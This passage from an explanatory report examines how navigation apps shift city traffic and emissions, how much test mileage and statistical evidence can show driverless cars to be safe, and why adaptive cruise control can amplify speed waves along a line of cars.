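| What drivers without the app know | Nobody has the app | Everybody has the app | Total effect of full adoption |
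|---|---|---|---|
| Only the route over the link | 4.25 | 3.75 | −0.50 |
| Only the two old routes | 3.50 | 3.75 | +0.25 |

Traffic under full adoption is identical in the two cases. Even perfect measurements of it could not show whether the app had helped, because that depends on how people drove before they used it.

Bayen had presented a simulation of a highway accident in which 20 percent of drivers used apps and queues at the exits made traffic worse on the highway itself. But he told Route Fifty that the effect on a whole region was "an open problem". He proposed that apps deliberately spread drivers over several routes, which would require competing companies to cooperate.

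### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

Google researchers reached a more favourable result. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated two versions of a day in December 2020 in Salt Lake City, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour on about 45,000 road segments. In the first, every car followed a route that people had really taken, according to phone location data. In the second, randomly chosen cars took the route that was quickest when they set out. The number of these cars matched the number of requests for directions that Google Maps had received.

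The rerouted drivers saved an average of 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5 and 3.4 percent, which implies that about half of the drivers were already on the best route. The true benefit might be larger, because some people in the first version were probably already following an app, and because the simulated drivers, unlike real users, could not change route on the way.

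This is better evidence than a comparison between users and non-users, since each driver made the same trip with and without the advice. But the paper reports only the rerouted drivers' savings, not whether other drivers' trips got faster or slower. In the commuter example, the same method would show users saving five minutes when a quarter of the drivers have the app, even though the town's average trip has become 38 seconds longer. The researchers also did not vary the adoption share.

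There are other reasons for caution. Traffic was unusually light because of the pandemic. The researchers expected greater savings once congestion returned, but they did not test this. At peak hours, simulated trip times typically differed by 25 percent from those recorded by Google Maps. These errors partly cancel out in an average, but they are large next to a saving of 6.5 percent. To avoid exaggerating the benefits, the researchers also left out trips that took more than 20 minutes or were more than twice as long as the shortest path, but this may have removed drivers caught in jams that the advice had caused.

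### Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia and colleagues did vary the adoption share. To estimate where people drive, they divided each city into one-kilometre squares and counted the trips between them in GPS records of private cars on Wednesday mornings. They then ran these trips in SUMO, the open-source simulator Google had also used, which moves each car individually through junctions, traffic lights and queues.

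The researchers requested routes for every trip from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services. They asked about future dates, so the services based their answers on typical traffic. To make drivers without an app misjudge travel times, the program multiplied the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5, then chose the route that came out quickest. For each service and each ten-point step in adoption, the researchers ran the simulation ten times with different drivers on the app, in both light and heavy traffic.

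Route diversity, defined as the number of road segments in use, rose by about 1 percent at most while adoption was low. Once adoption passed about 25 to 50 percent, depending on the city and service, route diversity began to fall, and at full adoption it was up to 14 percent lower than with no app. This happened with every service in all three cities. The effect on emissions was less uniform.

| City | Route diversity at full adoption | Emissions in light traffic at full adoption | Emissions in heavy traffic |
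|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% lower | 2.2–5.0% lower | Lowest at shares of 70–80% |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% lower | 6.6–11.1% lower | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% with Mapbox and Bing Maps |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% lower | From 3.7% lower to 2.4% higher | Lowest at shares of 20–70%; up to 9.1% higher at high shares |

One of the TomTom services offers "eco-routing", which accounts for fuel use as well as time. Emissions under eco-routing followed much the same pattern as under the ordinary services. A route that saves fuel for one car may no longer do so when hundreds of cars take it and have to queue.

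The researchers suggest that the cities differed because of where the apps sent the cars. In Florence, much of the traffic moved to a main road that had been only moderately busy and eventually filled up. In Milan, it moved to several roads with little traffic, and in Rome to a few that were already crowded. A test on an artificial street grid supports this explanation. When all cars made the same trip, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer roads. When the researchers added a second stream of cars that crossed the first, emissions stopped falling at high adoption, because using fewer roads does harm when it makes streams of traffic get in each other's way.

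These results seem to contradict the Berkeley models. In Los Angeles, apps moved traffic from highways to local streets, but in the Italian cities they moved it to highways and main roads. In Milan, the share of emissions on high-capacity roads rose from 10 to 26 percent. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Berkeley models these drivers stay on the highway, so an app can only move them off it, whereas in the Italian study they make random mistakes and spread across the whole network, so an app concentrates them on the main roads. Real drivers surely do some of both. The Berkeley models also used current travel times, which make a side street attractive when the highway is jammed, while the Italian routes reflected conditions on an ordinary day.

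The random mistakes may also explain some of the savings at low adoption, because an app can easily help a driver who believes that a road takes up to five times as long as it does. The researchers tried milder and stronger mistakes and found consistent results, but no one has measured how Romans would drive today without an app.

The simulation also fixed the number of trips, so it could not show whether people drive more when apps make driving easier. Its drivers could not turn away from a jam as it formed. Cornacchia and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the effect, because apps and drivers keep adapting to each other. That is possible, but live advice could also relieve crowded roads before emissions rise. The estimate for Rome should be treated with particular caution because it is based on trips by only 1,965 vehicles, compared with 15,997 in Milan.

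### A ten percent pilot in Rome

In the heavy-traffic simulations, emissions were lowest when between 20 and 70 percent of drivers used a service, depending on the service. If Rome had tested one of these services on a tenth of its drivers before allowing everyone to use it, the test would have missed the increase in emissions above that share.

| Service | Share with the lowest emissions in Rome | Emissions at high shares, compared with no app |
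|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% higher |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% higher |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% higher |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% higher |
| TomTom Shortest | 60% | No increase reported |
| TomTom Eco-routing | 70% | No increase reported |

At 10 percent adoption, emissions would still have been falling as adoption rose, whichever service was used. The pilot would have shown a small reduction, probably less than the 3.3 percent that the services averaged at their best adoption shares, and this result would have supported a recommendation to expand. Full adoption would then have raised emissions above their pre-app level for four of the six services, even if the pilot had accurately measured the effect at 10 percent.

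Staged deployment could have caught the problem if the city had kept measuring emissions. If the rollout had proceeded in steps of ten percentage points, emissions would have started to rise at the 30 percent stage under Bing Maps and at the 50 percent stage under Google Maps. A stopping rule, a threshold fixed in advance at which a rollout pauses or reverses, would need to compare each stage with the one before. A rule that compared each stage only with the period before the app would trigger late, because emissions can rise for several stages before they return to their original level.

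In practice, variation from one morning to the next could hide these changes, as it would have hidden the gains in Kaysi's simulations. Cornacchia and colleagues also point out that a company testing its own app would observe only its own users and miss how other drivers moved. Google Maps later ran an experiment in ten cities to measure traffic across whole networks.

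## Test miles and gradual exposure, 2016–2026

A driverless car can kill people, while a navigation app can slow traffic across a whole city without hurting anyone. Researchers who asked when to release driverless cars therefore began with deaths per mile and how far a test fleet must drive before anyone can compare it with human drivers.

### How many miles without a death

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

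Let λ be the number of deaths per mile, and assume that it stays constant and that deaths are independent of one another. A fleet then has a probability of e^(−λn) of driving n miles without a death. If it really has the human death rate, this probability falls to 5 percent when

n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is below that of human drivers. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

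A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. RAND estimated that measuring the death rate precisely would take 8.8 billion miles. At the human rate, about 96 deaths would occur over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on the reliability of machine-learning components, still calls proof by mileage impractical for rare catastrophic events.

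Some critics thought RAND should have counted something other than deaths. The website Driverless Future preferred counting fatal crashes, which changes the requirement only slightly, to 291 million miles. At 50 percent confidence, the requirement falls to 67 million. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, suggested counting all crashes. He reasoned in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from killing people, whoever is driving. By his reading of RAND's graph, counting all crashes would require a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year.

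Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagreed more sharply. He calculated that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need only millions of miles to meet a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes, although a fleet in Sweden, where such crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. But an average American driver would have a 90 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence by itself.

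Testers cannot safely replace ordinary miles with a few very hard situations either. Li and colleagues tested eight publicly available autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test but fail an easier one of the same kind.

### What driverless fleets have logged since

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But reaching that mileage does not complete RAND's test, which also requires that there be no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Instead, it groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury.

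Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, leaves freeways out of both datasets, and counts its crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals in graphs. The intervals in the table are approximate and come from a Poisson calculation on the counts that treats the human rate as exactly known.

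| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The estimate for serious injuries depends on three crashes, and three more would lower the reduction to 90 percent. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

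Earlier comparisons gave similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews a study by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so older human-driven cars explain little of the difference.

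Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and that it has no comparable mileage for taxi drivers or for sober drivers. It also raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

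The comparison also leaves out crashes in which a Waymo car's behaviour causes two other cars to collide but neither touches it. This omission matters more for measuring effects on other traffic. Waymo excludes these crashes to match police data, which also omit vehicles that made no contact. The evidence of fewer injuries is strong for the driving it covers, but it doesn't show that another company's cars would do as well.

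### Starting with a belief about safety

A new company has no record of this length, but it does have simulations, design reviews and track tests. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can use this evidence to estimate how probable different failure rates are before road testing, then update those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and a guess made for convenience can determine the result.

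Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that these cars are a hundred times safer than the target." The method uses the most pessimistic starting probabilities that fit this belief.

In this example, the pessimistic case puts the 90 percent on cars exactly a hundred times safer than the target, and the other 10 percent on cars only just worse than the target. Of all the cars that miss the target, these are the likeliest to have a clean record. After n miles without a death, the odds that the cars meet the target are

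(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.99λn)

95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9)/(0.99λ), or about 69 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this figure.

Most of the reduction in miles comes from the starting belief. An assessor who was only 50 percent sure would need 273 million miles, almost as many as in RAND's calculation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, accepts that the other evidence must support very strong beliefs. It suggests pairing the driving software with a simpler safety system that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues think this could work in a mine or a factory, but they doubt it would work on public roads, because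 a simple system may not recognise every dangerous situation.

### From a short safe period to a longer one

A company that wants to add a few cars next month needs reasonable confidence about the next stage, not proof that the fleet will be safe for its whole life. In what Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping," a period without mishaps justifies some further operation, which provides evidence for more.

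Let P be the assessor's starting confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Let k be the amount of future operation divided by the amount already completed without a mishap, both in trips or vehicle-miles. If there is a fault, let x be the probability that it would have stayed hidden until now. The probability that the next stage passes without a mishap is then at least the smallest value, for any x from 0 to 1, of

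[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The most worrying fault is one of moderate frequency, because a common fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next stage either. For P = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst fault has a 69 percent chance of having stayed hidden so far, and confidence in the next stage is still 95 percent, so one safe year justifies five more with a fleet of the same size.

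A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so the fleet can drive another five times its past mileage in only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 times as long as it has already been driving.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | The same in calendar time, for a steadily growing fleet | Starting confidence needed for 95% |
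|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

As the last row shows, the method supports predictions a hundred times further ahead than the record goes only if confidence was already about 95 percent before the first trip.

The formula can still help a company decide how fast to expand. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years in a restricted place such as a mine. If the fleet stays that size, its record would justify ten more years of operation. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record covers only about the next ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months. If total mileage doubles every year, the period never gets longer, however good the record.

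Bishop and colleagues consider a car on public roads. They suppose that the assessor is 80 percent sure its accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 percent confidence in each stage. If one test car drives safely for a month, the company could run three cars the next month and nine in the third, then keep all nine going for about 4.3 more months. The example covers only the first 100 vehicle-months, when the risk from such a low accident rate is still small enough to ignore.

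### What breaks the inference

The formula assumes that every trip has the same chance of a mishap and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones. Summer driving is therefore poor evidence about winter driving, and one test car cannot sample every region where a company plans to operate.

A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that a fault exists. This is reasonable in the early months, when a crash would be alarming, but any large fleet will eventually have a crash. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by the same group as the 2019 paper, extends conservative inference to records with a few failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. In most of its examples for driverless cars, confidence can still approach certainty after some failures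 if enough safe driving follows.

Software updates are a more persistent problem, since each one changes the system that drove the earlier miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that reuse those miles if there is good evidence that an update made the car safer. Waymo combines all its software releases in its crash comparison. Separating them would leave too few miles for each, although recent releases account for most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly.

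When a company enters a new city, its driving record elsewhere may count for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving those earlier miles a reduced weight. If an assessor decided that a mile in Phoenix was worth a tenth of a mile in a snowy city, Waymo's 92 million miles in Phoenix would count as 9.2 million. The method shows what follows from the chosen weight, but the assessor still has to justify that weight.

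Waymo's freeway service shows that confidence earned on one type of road can be lost on another. The company already had a long record on city streets when the service began in 2025. In 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo said the incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

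The assumption can also fail because of fleet size. The formula treats one car driving for 1,000 months and 1,000 cars driving for one month as the same amount of evidence. Bishop and colleagues suggest that roads may become safer as more driverless cars use them, in which case older evidence would overstate the risk. But miles driven by a single car cannot reveal system-wide effects or common-cause failures.

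Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, rejects bootstrapping from test miles altogether. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk and that phased releases of software updates have the same flaw. He would base fleet expansion on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each part.

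Early test miles reveal little about death rates. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 90 percent chance of covering a million miles without killing anyone. Gradual exposure usefully limits the number of people such cars could harm in the meantime. But it justifies expansion only if the company also has good evidence from elsewhere or measures something more frequent than deaths.

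### A stopping rule

If a company ran an ordinary 5 percent significance test on its fleet every week and paused at the first bad result, it would eventually pause a good fleet. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, solves this problem by allowing for repeated checks.

Suppose a company considers one stoppage per 10,000 miles acceptable, where a stoppage means that a car halts in traffic and needs help. It considers two unacceptable. After n miles and s stoppages, it calculates

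L = s × ln 2 − 0.0001n

L rises when the record fits the higher rate better and falls when it fits the lower one better. To keep the risk of either mistake at about 5 percent, the company expands the fleet if L falls to −ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.944, and pauses if L rises to +2.944. Between those values, it keeps the fleet at its current size and collects more miles.

With no stoppages, L reaches −2.944 after about 29,400 miles (2.944/0.0001). Each stoppage adds about 6,900 miles. The same test can compare the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles with twice that rate.

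| Events so far | Stoppages: expand after | Stoppages: pause if all occur within | Deaths: expand after | Deaths: pause if all occur within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,400 miles | – | 270 million miles | – |
| 2 | 43,300 miles | – | 397 million miles | – |
| 5 | 64,100 miles | 5,200 miles | 588 million miles | 48 million miles |
| 8 | 84,900 miles | 26,000 miles | 779 million miles | 239 million miles |

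A fleet would have to be lucky or very good to achieve the result in the first row. Cars that average exactly one stoppage per 10,000 miles have a 5 percent chance of driving 29,400 miles without any. They would need to drive an average of about 86,000 miles before the test reached a decision. For deaths, a fleet with the human death rate would need to drive an average of about 790 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the test would take less than four hours for stoppages and almost four years for deaths.

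### Events that warn early

A rule that counts frequent events can stop a rollout while the fleet is still small, but only if those events are related to harm. For example, an update might halve stoppages by making cars more likely to keep driving when they can't reliably identify what is ahead, and a more dangerous car would then pass the test sooner.

Safety researchers call measures such as near misses "leading indicators". One of the best known is the disengagement, when a test car hands control back to a human. Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that past disengagements help predict future ones, which is useful for planning, but they warned against using the trend to assess safety.

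The overall crash rate may be an imperfect guide to the rate of more serious crashes. Bishop's 2016 shortcut works if the same proportion of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. At 7.1 million miles, however, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of injury crashes was 80 percent lower. Predicting injuries from police-reported crashes would have underestimated the benefit, and with another company's cars it might overestimate it.

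Researchers have also looked for warning signs within a single trip. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a doctoral thesis (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), describes a program that learned the normal pattern of a drone's control signals and raised an alarm when the pattern became unusual. Odd navigation patterns came before as many as 89 percent of unsafe states, and the program warned up to 50 seconds ahead. Its precision in detecting the drone's uncertainty reached 96 percent, but uncertainty often passes without danger. A company would also need to know how many alarms were not followed by an unsafe state, because crews who get too many false alarms may stop responding.

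As its fleet grows, a company could check its indicator by testing whether the cities, routes or software versions with more stoppages also have more injuries. Until it has done so, it makes sense to pause after a bad result and expand only by a small step after a good one. California's freeway order was based on much the same reasoning, since driving into a closed work zone is obviously dangerous even if nobody gets hurt the first few times.

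### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their deployment leads to more road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They estimated road deaths under hundreds of assumptions about the future.

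Over the long term, waiting to introduce autonomous vehicles led at best to about as many deaths as introducing them early, and in some cases to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the savings from early release at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

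Early release can save several hundred thousand lives only if the cars become much safer once they are in use. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If every car drove itself tomorrow and was 10 percent safer, about 3,500 fewer people would die each year, or 106,000 over 30 years. Early release therefore saves the most lives if the cars improve mainly by driving among the public. If developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and a small fleet, waiting leads to fewer additional deaths.

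A company would need about 94 billion miles of driving to tell, by counting deaths, whether its cars were 10 percent safer than human drivers or no safer. That figure allows a 5 percent chance of finding an improvement that isn't there and a 5 percent chance of missing a real one. To drive that far, the company would have to release the cars widely before it knew whether they met the standard for release. A larger margin would be easier to detect, and proposed standards have ranged from twice to a hundred times as safe as human drivers.

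Koopman's objection also applies to RAND's argument, though he was not replying to it. Kalra and Groves compare total deaths, whereas Koopman is concerned with the people on the road during the early stages, who bear the risk if the company's estimate is wrong. RAND makes a good case against demanding near-perfection from cars already known to be safer, but its argument gives much less support to a company that only expects its cars to be safer.

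This dispute now matters less for Waymo on city streets. Its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes exceeds RAND's 75 percent standard, as does the lower end of the interval. Waymo achieved this by expanding city by city, an approach RAND's comparison did not include. Companies with new cars, and Waymo itself on freeways, still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What a crash rate leaves out

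In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times. Whether robotaxis reduce a city's total crashes depends on what they replace.

Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80 percent, which it considers unrealistic. This threshold is wrong. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, each mile of human driving would have to be replaced by more than five miles of robotaxi driving to cancel the safety benefit. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride and no human driving adds some crash risk from the first mile.

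Suppose that 150 miles of robotaxi travel, including empty trips between passengers, replace 100 miles of human driving. Injury crashes would fall by 73 percent, but those trips would put 50 percent more traffic on the roads. Growth in total driving could therefore slow everyone down while the safety figures improve, and so could the way robotaxis behave in traffic. Waymo's comparison counts a crash in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. If everyone behind the car brakes in time, the stop doesn't raise the crash rate, however long the queue.

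## Automated cars following one another, 2018–2026

A long queue can form even when no car has stopped and nothing blocks the road. In 2008 a Japanese team led by Yuki Sugiyama put 22 cars on a circular single-lane track 230 metres long, with drivers setting off at a steady 30 km/h. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the online mathematics magazine Plus, traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave of slow traffic formed and travelled backwards around the circle. Some cars nearly stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front.

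The track had no junctions or lane changes, so the jam must have come from the way people follow one another. When a car slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder. The next driver does the same. On an emptier road the gaps are long enough to absorb these delays, but above a certain density the slowdown grows. Cars that control their own speed could weaken or strengthen such waves, depending on how each responds to the car ahead.

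### How a small dip grows

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes back along the line. Suppose that a car's speed swings regularly above and below its average at frequency ω. The speed of the car behind will swing at the same frequency. The follower's gain, G(ω), is the size of its swings divided by the size of the swings ahead. The line is string stable if

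G(ω) ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

The condition must hold at every frequency because a car that smooths out quick jolts may still amplify slow surges. In a line of identical cars the gains multiply, so a swing that each car scales by a factor of G is Gⁿ times as large after n followers.

If the lead car briefly slows by 2 km/h and each follower slows by 10 percent more than the car ahead, the first follower slows by 2.2 km/h, the tenth by 5.2 and the twenty-fifth by almost 22. If each follower instead slows by 10 percent less than the car ahead, the first follower slows by 1.8 km/h and the twenty-fifth by 0.14. In a test with one follower, the two designs would differ by only 0.4 km/h, too little for a passenger to notice or a crash test to record.

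### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car when necessary to keep a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead. The driver remains responsible for the car. Researchers once expected ACC to smooth traffic. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) cites Treiber and Helbing, who reported in 2001 that equipping only 20 percent of vehicles with driver assistance could almost eliminate congestion.

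To find out what cars on the market actually did, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. One car at a time followed a leader with its ACC on, while the leader changed speed in steps or slowed by 6 to 20 miles per hour for five seconds. The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a model to each car's behaviour. Leaving out a delay for the sensors, the model is

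acceleration = k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, η the gap at a standstill, h the time gap, v the car's own speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. If u swings at frequency ω, the gain follows from

G(ω)² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²]

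This is at most 1 at every frequency only if

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

A longer time gap and a stronger response to the speed of the car ahead both help. With the team's fitted values, the left side is between 0.30 and 0.89 across the seven cars at their shortest and longest gap settings. This is well below the required 2, and the sensor delay raises that requirement further. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their analysis and found all seven cars unstable at both settings.

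They then checked one model with a real line of cars. Seven identical sedans, with ACC on its shortest gap setting, followed a computer-controlled leader at 50 mph. When the leader slowed to 44 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh follower dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, and the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 percent per car.

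The fitted model had correctly predicted that the dip would grow, but not that it would become large enough to switch off the seventh car's ACC. A manufacturer that looked for string instability could therefore detect it with two cars and a mathematical model, but might underestimate its severity. In simulations, the severity also varied between car models. One mid-size SUV on its shortest following setting could not keep its ACC on in a line of more than four cars, while a hybrid hatchback could in a line of 15.

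Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 electric car with unstable ACC could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. Human drivers also cause waves, and the test of the seven models did not include them for comparison, so ACC might still have been an improvement over human driving.

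### Comparing ACC with human drivers

Makridis, Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2020), in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, describe three sets of tests with 11 adaptive cruise control (ACC) models, two on Italian motorways and one at AstaZero, a Swedish test track. In the first motorway test, with two or three cars, people in the following cars sometimes felt uncomfortable when the leader changed speed, because ACC reacted late. The team therefore tried a line of five cars, and found that changes in the leader's speed grew as they passed back through the line with ACC on, while human drivers absorbed them.

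Makridis and colleagues point out that an attentive driver can look several cars ahead, while ACC detects only one or two. ACC was also slow to respond, taking about two seconds in the two motorway cases they show. Many traffic simulations had modeled it as responding instantly, which may explain some of the early optimism. *Empirical study on the properties of adaptive cruise control systems* (2020) reports that response times at AstaZero ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and that even slight changes in the slope of the road set off instability.

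The human drivers on the motorway did much better than those on Sugiyama's track, but they had easier conditions. The researchers avoided rush hour, and the drivers left irregular gaps that took up more road than ACC's gaps did in steady traffic. Sugiyama's drivers were packed onto a small circle and had less room to absorb a slowdown. The motorway tests therefore do not show that people would outperform ACC in dense traffic.

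Cars on ACC needed 2.7 to 20.5 percent more energy at the wheels than the same cars with human drivers. This comparison is weaker still, because people drove the southbound trip and ACC controlled the three middle cars on the way back. Differences in the road or traffic could account for part of the gap.

### Longer gaps and hills

In October 2019 the same group rented ten cars of various makes and drove them for two days at ZalaZONE, a test track in Hungary. Ciuffo and colleagues compared short, medium and long time gaps at 30 and 40 km/h on a nearly flat circular area. They measured how much a dip in speed grew between the first car behind the leader and the last car in the line, and how many fewer cars per hour could pass while the line was speeding up again.

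| Time gap | Size of the dip by the last car | Loss of flow after a 20 km/h dip | On a course with hills and curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 cars per hour | Unstable |
| Medium | Roughly unchanged | 106 cars per hour | Not tested |
| Long | Almost halved | 4 cars per hour | Unstable, but less so |

The flow figures come from one test at each setting, but the pattern of growth held at different speeds and with the cars in different orders. At the short setting, the last of five followers also needed 35 to 71 percent more energy at the wheels than the leader.

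Long gaps did not fully solve the problem. On the hilly course, the leader kept an almost constant speed, yet the cars behind it formed waves where a downhill stretch turned uphill. In one short-gap run, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Long gaps also reduce how many cars a road can carry. In steady traffic, only the short setting came close to the 2,000 cars per hour per lane that human drivers achieved. The short setting would do better in a test that measured only steady flow, but it lost much of its advantage after a large disturbance.

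Putting one or two cars on the long setting in the middle of a short-gap line reduced the loss of flow considerably. One model, a Toyota RAV4, also appeared to damp disturbances on both tracks, though its place in the line may have helped. Radio links between cars are another possible solution. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Milanés and Shladover in which cars that exchanged data avoided the instability of ordinary ACC.

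### Newer systems

All these cars dated from 2019 or earlier, and it is not clear that newer ones avoid the problem. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, warn that current ACC cars may fail to meet even the simpler requirement of platoon stability, that a line of cars settles down once its leader drives steadily. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether ACC stabilises traffic, including evidence that the time-gap setting strongly influences the outcome.

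Cars that drive themselves without supervision may behave differently. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) cites research by Hu and colleagues in which highly automated cars kept longer gaps than human drivers. Longer gaps should improve stability according to the formula above, but a car that reacts late or weakly can still amplify a slowdown. One of the learned drivers in the Ego2Flow simulations performed strongly when tested alone but still let slowdowns grow along a line of cars.

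### One car that calmed a ring

A car can also damp waves that human drivers create. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama's experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Once a wave had formed, one car began driving differently.

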